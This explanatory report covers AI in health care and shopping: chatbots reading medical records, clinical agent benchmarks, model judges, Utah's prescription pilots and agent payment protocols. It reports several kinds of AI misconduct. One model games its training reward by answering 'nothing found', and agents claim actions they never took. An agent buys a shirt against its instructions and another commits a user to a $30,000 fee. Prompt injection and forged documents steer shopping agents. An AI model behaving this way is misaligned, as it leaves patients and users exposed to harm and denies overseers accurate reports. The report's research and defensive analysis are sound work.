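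The findings did not help in the emergencies. Without them, 46.9% of answers were not urgent enough, compared with 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The diabetes case shows how extra data might mislead. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants. With lab results, it did not in 5 of 16, and some of its explanations described normal values as reassuring. Similarly, for one patient with suicidal thoughts, the crisis banner appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests are a poor guide to suicide risk.

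These findings were also recent, selected by doctors and relevant to the complaint. A connected record may contain ten years of results, most of them irrelevant to the patient's question, and some entries may be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medicine can remain listed after a patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to check important details against the original source.

An outdated medication list can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what it leaves out. Suppose Elena stopped taking the blood thinner warfarin in spring, but her record still lists it. If she asks about ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in people on warfarin, ChatGPT may warn her against it unnecessarily. If instead a second clinic prescribed warfarin last week and she hasn't connected that clinic's records, the list available to ChatGPT won't include warfarin, and it may tell her that ibuprofen is fine. Without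 any connected record, it might have asked which medicines she takes. A list that looks complete could make both Elena and the model less likely to check.

Elena can correct the list in her ChatGPT profile, which should help with later questions. But the hospital's record stays wrong until she tells the hospital, so her doctor and chatbot could work from different lists.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions with no record, with an accurate record, and with a record that has a few outdated or missing entries. Doctors would then grade the answers without knowing which record, if any, ChatGPT had been given. OpenAI reports that physicians tested the product extensively with connected data before the July release, but its announcement gives no results from such a comparison.

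### Lawsuits and state inquiries

The lawsuit that people most often connect with this product provides little evidence about it. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 July 2026, two days before the wider release. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, he alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about his symptoms and encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner. He went to hospital on 13 July 2025 with blood clots in both lungs, which he attributes to weeks of limited movement.

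Winters used GPT-4o from June 2024, and his medical emergency came almost six months before ChatGPT Health existed. He had shared lab results and images with the chatbot himself. His case therefore doesn't show what happens when patients connect their records, even if everything in the complaint is true. It is relevant to ChatGPT Health mainly because he asks the court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. No ruling on the claims has been reported so far.

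Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for hospital managers, describes a similar suit by a Texas couple whose son died of an overdose. It also involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI told the publication that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots alone for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. The disclaimer is clear, but the company also advertises how well its models recognise when someone needs urgent care, which makes people likely to ask them.

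Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over alleged safety risks, and eight more states filed their own suits under consumer-protection law on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that dangerous medical advice is one of many allegations, most of which concern children and other vulnerable users. It also reports that OpenAI pointed to its age-specific protections in reply. In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the suits as allegations. California's autumn subpoena is part of a separate investigation into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

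The inquiry most relevant to connected medical records began on 12 June, when a group of states led by New York sent OpenAI a subpoena. It covers how the company handles consumer and health data, among other subjects, according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The states could learn from the subpoenaed documents how many employees have seen patients' records and how often health data has reached another service by mistake, but they have not reported any findings.

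## How reliable are agents that work inside hospital records?

OpenAI's chatbot reads a copy of a patient's record and can't change the original. Agents built for doctors can have access to the original record, which other staff use to choose drugs and doses. Such agents already retrieve lab results, record vital signs and place orders for medicines, tests and referrals, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026).

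The harm an error can do depends on the task. Suppose Daniel is in hospital with weak kidneys, and his doctor wants to know whether he needs extra potassium. Weak kidneys remove potassium slowly, and too much of it can stop the heart.

| Task | Possible error | What it could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact | The agent reports last month's potassium level as today's | The doctor treats a problem Daniel no longer has | The doctor, if she opens the lab results |
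| Summarise the chart | The summary leaves out his kidney disease | She chooses a dose that is too high for him | Someone who already knows Daniel |
| Draft a note from a recorded visit | The note lists a water pill he said he had stopped | Later staff treat the note as fact | The doctor who signs it, if she remembers what he said |
| Prepare an order | The draft contains ten times the right dose | Nothing, until the doctor signs | The doctor who signs it |
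| Place an order | The same order goes straight to the pharmacy | Daniel gets an overdose | A pharmacist or nurse, or nobody |

In the first four tasks, a doctor can still check the agent's work before it affects the patient. How much this helps depends on how carefully she checks, and a wrong fact from a task near the top of the table can lead her to place a harmful order herself.

### Why records are hard to read

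A single patient's record in FHIR format can exceed 800,000 lines, according to earlier work cited in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026). This is far more than a model can take in at once, so software has to select what the model sees. Numeric codes and repetition make up much of the text. In the invented records that Pator used, every refill creates a new prescription entry, so a patient with a long illness can have hundreds of entries for a handful of drugs.

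FHIR also spreads facts over several linked entries. A prescription may give the dose but link to another entry for the drug's name. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, add that two hospitals can store the same fact in different kinds of entry and leave different optional fields empty. An agent that works well in one hospital may therefore look in the wrong place in another.

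Some entries conflict. For example, two blood tests can give different estimates of how well a patient's kidneys work, and a doctor has to decide which to trust. Other entries are out of date, like the warfarin still listed in Elena's record.

Knorr and colleagues tested how well agents find facts in such records. They used questions from FHIR-AgentBench, which contains 2,931 questions from clinicians about real patients whose identifying details had been removed. The best earlier system, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, answered about 50% correctly.

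They then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question eight times, a second model marked the answers, and the training made the steps behind correct answers more likely. Its score on 424 validation questions rose from 20% to 77%. A hospital could run a model of this size on its own computers, so the records wouldn't have to leave the hospital.

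The model improved partly by learning the conventions of one server with 100 patients, and it was not tested on another hospital's records. It also did worse on questions about medicines, where it had to follow the link from a prescription to the drug's name. Knorr and colleagues consider 77% well below what high-stakes clinical use requires.

For 110 of the 424 questions, the right answer was that the record contained nothing relevant. The model learned to give this answer first because it was the easiest way to earn a reward. A false "nothing found" could be especially dangerous in a hospital. If the agent wrongly tells Daniel's doctor that he has no recorded allergies, she has no entry to open and check.

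### The same medicines in four formats

Pator's own experiment looked at how developers present data to the model, which they often decide for convenience. He gave five open models the prescriptions of 200 invented patients in each of four formats and asked which medicines were active. The table shows three of the formats for two of the models, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Raw FHIR data | Plain English sentences | Timeline |
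|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small) | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (larger) | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.87 |

The small model did much better with plain English, though this format also listed the active medicines first under their own heading, so part of the task was already done. The larger model did best with the raw data. With the timeline, it scored zero for 25 of the 200 patients. A hospital that changes its model may therefore also have to change its data format, and would need to test the two together.

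Models left out active medicines more often than they listed wrong ones. Pator states that this held for all 20 combinations of model and format, but his results show it for 15, with a tie in the other five. The smaller models began to miss medicines once a patient took more than about seven to ten, and these patients are the most at risk from a wrong list.

The larger model's high score of 0.996 came from a task that was easier than a real one. The model only had to copy out the entries marked "active", and the test counted every such mark as correct. If Daniel's record still marks his old water pill as active, a model that copies perfectly will repeat the mistake.

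### PhysicianBench

MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, was an early test of agents that both read health records and write to them. Most of its 300 tasks are single steps, such as retrieving a lab value or placing one order. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate of about 70% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and say it often failed because of strict formatting rules. The MedAgentBench server confirms an order without saving it, so the benchmark tests what an agent tries to do.

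*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a much harder successor. Its 100 tasks are based on real cases at Stanford in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The specialist had to read the patient's chart, work out what was wrong or what to do next, and reply. The tasks cover 21 specialties, including cardiology, oncology and psychiatry.

The records come from real patients, so they keep much of the mess of real charts, which invented records usually lack. Liu and colleagues started with de-identified data, then shifted dates and altered some personal details and clinical values to protect privacy further. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

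Each task runs on its own FHIR server, which holds one patient's record. The agent has 14 tools for searching lab results, diagnoses, prescriptions and notes, and for creating medication orders, test orders, referrals, appointments and messages to the patient. A typical task takes 27 tool calls.

Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, or about seven per task. Some checkpoints cover whether the agent found the right data or interpreted it properly, and others cover its orders and written notes. For an order, software checks the server for an entry with the right drug, dose and frequency. Other language models help grade the reasoning and the notes. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

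| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% |

The scoring is strict. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would complete only about 48% of tasks with seven checkpoints. A forgotten follow-up test counts as much as a wrong drug, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would harm half its patients. Liu and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so we can't tell how far behind doctors they are on these tasks.

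Averaged across models, about half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that they seldom reached the wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Such omissions are better than a wrong diagnosis but harder for a busy doctor to spot, because everything on the page is correct.

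Another 19% of the failed checkpoints concerned orders. In the most common of these failures, the agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. A colleague who reads in Daniel's chart that someone has arranged a heart scan will probably not arrange another, and the missing order may go unnoticed until the results fail to arrive.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart. In one case, it described a patient as not taking a type of stomach medicine that the record listed. GPT-5.5 reported such details more accurately. It averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think this extra searching explains part of its lead.

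All the patients came from one health system, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But an agent that reliably completes only 28% of tasks needs someone to check everything it does, and a doctor who has to retrace 27 tool calls may not save much time.

### Can another model catch the errors?

A hospital might ask a second model to review the first one's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, offers some support for this idea. In studies that compared model judges with human experts, the two often agreed moderately or strongly, but agreement varied a lot by task. Most of that work concerned written text, but Ghafouri's study, from November 2026, tested whether judges notice dangerous actions.

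Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 altered copies, each with one planted error. She gave correct and altered runs separately to six open models to judge. The table shows how often a majority of the models flagged each kind of error when they could see the agent's calls, its reasoning and the data the record system had returned.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
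| Wrong patient | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 100% |
| Skipped a required lab check | 95% |
| Claimed an action it had not taken | 90% |
| Ignored a lab result | 85% |
| Misreported a value from the record | 35% |
| All errors | 87% |

The judges were good at detecting a strange dose or the wrong patient but poor at detecting a misreported value, the error in the first row of Daniel's table. Ghafouri read the explanations behind 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine, the judge had identified that the value contradicted the record but still approved the run.

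A majority vote can also hide a weak judge. Despite its extra medical training, the model MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

Judges' accuracy depends heavily on what they can see. When judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell good runs from bad. When they saw everything, they flagged about 6% of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning made them 18 percentage points worse at catching misreported values. A reviewer should therefore see the calls and the record, but probably not the agent's explanation of them.

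Ordinary software with fixed rules caught 71% of the planted errors. It caught every skipped lab check but no wrong codes. Together, the software and a majority of the judges caught 97%. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but we can learn little from it about false alarms. Ghafouri had used the same software to select the correct runs, so the software could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

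False alarms become a serious problem when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right. In 10,000 runs, the judge would flag about 85 of the 100 faulty runs, but also roughly 255 correct ones. Doctors may soon stop reading the warnings if three in four are wrong.

Ghafouri worked alone, used short simulated tasks and fairly small models, and planted one error at a time, so the detection rates may not apply to a larger judge or a longer task. But the weakest result suggests a simple improvement. Software can check exactly whether a reported potassium level matches the one in the record, so a hospital doesn't need a model to judge that.

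A judge may also face deliberate attacks, since researchers have shown that planted text can steer clinical models towards unsafe recommendations.

### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

Many doctors already use a simpler tool called an ambient scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes it as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in health care. Many physicians say it reduces paperwork and burnout, but insurers and regulators worry that it may raise bills because the notes document more diagnoses and more complex care.

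Pator cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues that checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. The study found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. Even at these rates, errors add up because doctors write many notes. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and each note has 30 sentences, about nine of the day's 600 sentences would contain something invented.

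Those rates are for drafts, so they don't show how many errors remain after a doctor has read and signed the note. Counting the doctor's edits wouldn't show this, because many edits only change the style. A hospital could learn more by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings. It would then know how often the scribe was wrong and how often the doctor noticed.

Omissions are probably harder to correct than inventions. A doctor who reads in a draft that Daniel has diabetes may remember that he doesn't. If the draft leaves out his dizziness, she has to remember it herself, perhaps after seeing ten other patients. Having a second model check the draft may not help much. Ghafouri cites a study in which judges of AI-written notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions.

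Once the doctor signs the note, the error becomes part of the chart and can spread like the false penicillin allergy in the first section. If the scribe missed that Daniel had stopped his water pill, the next doctor might adjust another drug on the assumption that he still takes it. The recording would show the mistake, but doctors at later visits usually read only the notes.

In PhysicianBench, most failures in the written notes followed from an earlier error by the same agent. This is some evidence that errors carry forward within a single task, but it doesn't show how often a wrong sentence survives from one visit to the next.

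### Prescription renewals in Utah

Around the start of 2026, Utah and the startup Doctronic began a pilot in which an AI chatbot handles prescription renewals. After a patient confirms her identity, the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about her health, including side effects. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor.

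The pilot has fairly narrow limits. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a list of 190 common medicines the system can renew, which excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The state later removed two medicines from the list.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Several news reports described an AI that prescribes without a doctor, because the original plan was for doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the system would renew that class by itself.

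Utah has published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises them as percentages, which for 1,000 requests would give the following numbers.

| The system's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result |
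| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the doctor found this too cautious |

The 65 cases matter most, because a fully automatic system would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy. Many would probably have been harmless, since a doctor who asks for a blood test often finds a normal result. But it isn't clear from the figures how many of the 65 patients had a real problem.

The doctors also based their decisions on the information the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the medicine caused it. Origo adds that the results are based on a limited number of cases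 and on reports from doctors in the programme.

Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company reviewed these cases itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. One of its founders has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Agreement with doctors can't show that the system is safer than they are, because a system that always agreed with them would be only as safe as they are.

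If doctors reviewed 250 prescriptions and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83. That might be acceptable for a mild medicine, but the state would want a much larger sample for one that can damage the kidneys.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also warns that a vendor may expand an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

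The state has since approved more pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that has prescribed eight acne creams and gels since October, including to patients who have never used them. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, once a week. After that, the physician will check at least 10% once a month. Nolla consulted the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

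A 10% sample can easily miss a rare error. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 out of 200 in a month, the chance of seeing a mistake would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Such a low chance of detection seems tolerable for acne cream, where the main side effects are redness and dryness. It would be harder to defend for August AI's refill system, the second that Utah has approved, because that system covers long-term medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that prescribers will at first review the system's refills in advance and will switch to reviewing them afterward only in later phases.

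### Where the FDA draws the line

Utah can suspend its own rules on who may prescribe, but not federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. For many devices, a company has to show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before it can sell them.

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently rather than rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

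By that test, an agent that suggests a potassium dose and shows Daniel's doctor the lab results behind it could be exempt, but one that sends the order without her could not, because no professional reviews the recommendation. Cases in between are less clear. If a recommendation draws on dozens of searches through a huge record, the doctor may have the sources but no realistic chance to check them.

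Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts believe the company needs FDA permission, but its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it. In January, the FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its remit. By July, the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the strictest conditions on Utah's prescribing systems come from their agreements with the state.

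The state's figures measure whether doctors agreed with renewals, and the benchmarks measure whether agents made correct entries on a test server, but neither measures what happens to patients, such as whether their medicine still works or whether they recover. Faster renewals could well prevent harm, because some patients run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment. A trial could assign patients at random to the AI system or to their usual clinic, then count missed doses, drug reactions and hospital visits over a year. The trial would need many thousands of patients, because serious reactions to routine medicines are rare. Utah would have to start it before automatic renewals became the norm.

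## What happens when an agent can spend money?

In Utah's first pilot, a doctor still had to approve each prescription renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Online shopping usually has no second person to approve a purchase. If an agent chooses the goods and pays for them, the payment alone doesn't show whether the shopper wanted them.

Most people are still cautious about letting an AI agent spend their money. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites a survey in which 50% of Americans had made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. According to an industry specialist quoted by Payments Dive, agents mainly pay for subscriptions, bills and repeat or low-value purchases, mostly at large retailers.

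### Why card payments fit agents badly

When a shopper pays by card online, the shop's payment processor sends her card details through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the details and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. The system assumes that whoever uses the card is the cardholder or someone she controls, such as an assistant who buys the office coffee.

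If a cardholder tells her bank that she didn't authorise a payment, the bank can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The shop then loses the money unless it can show that she authorised it. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, asks how a shop can show this when an agent started the payment. Until there is an accepted form of proof, shops will probably rely on their existing fraud and bot filters, which tend to block agents.

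The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it the card number, but this gives it far more spending power than it needs. A payment token with built-in limits is much safer. The table compares the two for an errand with a $150 budget.

| | Card number | Limited token |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | At any shop that accepts the card | At one named shop |
| How much it can spend | Up to the credit limit | 150 dollars |
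| How long it works | Until the card expires or the bank cancels it | One day |

In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, the startup founder Bretton Auerbach warns that an agent could mistake a fake website for a real shop and paste the shopper's card number into it. If the agent used a token limited to one shop instead, a thief who got the token couldn't spend it anywhere else. But the token doesn't record what the shopper wanted, so the agent could still use it to buy the wrong thing from that shop.

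### Who signs what under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide the missing record of what a user authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. AP2 calls these records mandates and has them digitally signed. The signature shows which key signed a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

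The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and to the shop's payment processor. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows.

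1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.
3. The user reads the details and confirms them, for example with her fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with her key.
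4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.
7. The processor signs a Payment Receipt, and the shop signs a Checkout Receipt.

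Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the signed basket. If anyone changes the price, even by a cent, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail.

If the user wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she first approves open mandates on the trusted surface. These name the agent's key, so another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider check the purchase against her limits. If the shop is unsure what she wants, it can bring her back to approve the final basket.

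| Record | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if she is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for a future purchase (open mandates) | Nobody, as the purchase doesn't need them | The user |
| Goods and price | The shop | The shop |
| Approval of the final purchase (closed mandates) | The user | The agent |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | The shop and the payment processor |

After the purchase, the shop can prove which goods the mandate covered, and the credential provider can prove that the payment was within the approved limits. The shopper can prove that a $400 charge broke her $150 limit. But the specification lists the agent and the shop as the parties that may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, so she may have to get her evidence from a company she is in dispute with.

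The signatures are also weaker evidence of the user's approval than they appear. In one version of the system, the company that provides the agent signs the user's mandates with its own key. The mandate then proves only that the company reported the user's approval, so its value depends on how far the bank trusts the company.

Another weak point is AP2's rule against using the same open mandate for two purchases. The agent must not present a mandate again unless it received a rejection the first time. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A shop that sees only its own order may not know about an earlier purchase elsewhere, so the credential provider would have to track how often each mandate is used.

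### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, together with a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. ACP focuses on checkout, including how an agent sends an order and how the shop returns the price, delivery options and confirmation. AP2 puts more emphasis on signed evidence of what the user approved. Stripe's payment token is limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time, much like the token in the earlier table. The shop remains the seller and handles returns. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back purchases inside ChatGPT and let more shops use their own checkout pages.

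The card networks run their own schemes alongside these protocols. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues tokens tied to a particular agent, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent identify itself to a shop with a signed message, so the shop can tell it apart from a malicious bot. Mastercard has also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of a shopper's instructions. The networks have an advantage over other designers because their rules already determine how banks and shops settle chargebacks. AP2 only provides evidence, and its specification leaves others to resolve disputes.

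### The boots that weren't waterproof

Suppose Nadia asks her agent for "waterproof boots, under 150 dollars" and tells it to wait for a sale. The agent needs open mandates for this. The price limit is easy to express in cents.

`{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 14999}`

The "waterproof" requirement is much harder to express. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines only two limits for an open Checkout Mandate: a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable product numbers. The agent therefore has to turn "waterproof" into a list of boots before Nadia signs anything.

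The agent finds three pairs of boots. Two are waterproof, but the third, the Ridge 2 Winter Boot, is only water-resistant, so it keeps out a light shower but not a puddle. Nadia sees three product names on her phone and confirms them with her fingerprint. Nine days later, the Ridge 2 drops to 140 dollars and the agent buys it.

Every check passes. The shop and the product are on Nadia's list, the price is within the limit, the mandates haven't expired and all the signatures are valid. The mandates establish that this list was approved with her key, that this agent made the purchase and that the shop sold the pair it named. They would quickly refute a false claim that a thief had bought the boots.

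The fairest outcome depends on why the wrong pair was on the list. The mandates can't establish that, because most of the evidence is outside them.

| Reason | Evidence | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| The shop wrongly described the boots as waterproof | A copy of the product page from that day | The shop |
| The agent confused "water-resistant" with "waterproof" | The agent's log and Nadia's original request | The agent's provider |
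| The screen clearly stated "not waterproof" and Nadia approved it anyway | A record of what the screen displayed | Nadia |
| The seller hid an instruction to recommend the boots on the page | The full text the agent read | The seller |

An earlier version of AP2 might have helped more here. According to the old AP2 documentation, its Intent Mandate could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, so the record Nadia signed might have included the word "waterproof". The current example of an open Checkout Mandate has product numbers, product names and shops, but no ordinary-language description of the request.

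Developers can add new kinds of limit, so an industry group could define one for waterproof footwear. The shop would then check the boots against its own product data, which might be wrong. Many wishes, such as wanting a present that won't embarrass a fourteen-year-old, are also harder to define than waterproofing.

If Nadia were present for the final purchase, she could look at the boots again. Having the buyer present is probably the best protection for goods that are hard to describe, though someone who approves many purchases may stop reading the details.

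In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a simpler failure. A user asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the three records. This can happen if the agent uses a login that the user approved weeks earlier for her whole shopping account. A shop that required a Checkout Mandate would have refused the order because she never signed one.

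Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show the user those limits before the agent starts. He also discusses the AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep records of their actions, but would not explicitly require records that connect the agent, the shop and the payment service.

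### A 30,000-dollar fee at Davos

An agent can cost its user money even without access to a payment card. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CBS News, citing the New York Times, reports that the agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

The agent came from Tasklet, a company that automates office tasks. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can occur when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. He also doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet, because they are "fundamentally hard to trust". His warning is more credible because he sells agents himself.

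A spending limit on a card might not have prevented this, because an agent that can send email can agree to a fee and leave its user to pay it. A company could require a person to approve any message that accepts a price, though software would have to recognise those messages.

It is less clear whether the user has to honour such an agreement. Most US states have a law under which software can form a contract without a person reviewing it. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's October 2025 briefing, courts had yet to apply the traditional rules about human agents to autonomous AI systems. Under those rules, the outcome depends on what authority the agent had and what the other side could reasonably believe. For example, a conference organiser might reasonably believe that an assistant writing from a founder's email account can speak for him.

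### How agents behave in a market

Individual cases don't show how well agents buy and sell in general. In November 2025, Microsoft Research released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customer agents look for restaurants or home repairs and business agents send them offers. The standard experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers gave each customer a set of wishes and a value for meeting them, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

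The customer agents strongly favoured the first acceptable offer. Replying first gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer did. If real agents behave this way, businesses have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices or improve their service. More search results also didn't reliably lead to better purchases, partly because most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

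The researchers then had some businesses try to manipulate the customers with fake awards, false claims of popularity, warnings about competitors or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection redirected all payments to the dishonest businesses. The small models were also vulnerable to ordinary sales tricks such as false credentials.

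In 2025, researchers at Columbia and Yale let agents choose products in a mock online shop, randomly varying the products' order, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page substantially affected its sales, and the positions that sold best differed between models. A seller could also gain market share by slightly changing a product's description to suit the model.

That kind of influence may be harder to prevent than prompt injection. A product description that emphasises "all-weather comfort" contains no hidden instruction for a filter to find, yet it might persuade an agent to put Nadia's boots on its list. Newer models are generally better at resisting planted instructions, but that doesn't show how well they resist a flattering product page. Retailers are already trying to influence chatbots' recommendations, according to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy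 risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Anthropic tested an agent as a seller in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from the safety company Andon Labs. Claude chose products, set prices and answered customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

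Some of the agent's mistakes were basic. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

In a second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent better tools and added another agent to manage it. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the agents were still too easy to persuade, and they nearly agreed to buy onions in advance at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal used forged company documents to get a version of the system to give away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

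These were small tests in offices where people enjoyed trying to trick the agent. A real shop would have fewer customers like that, but it would also have some professional thieves. A minimum price enforced by ordinary software would have prevented many of the bad sales, however persuasive the customer was.

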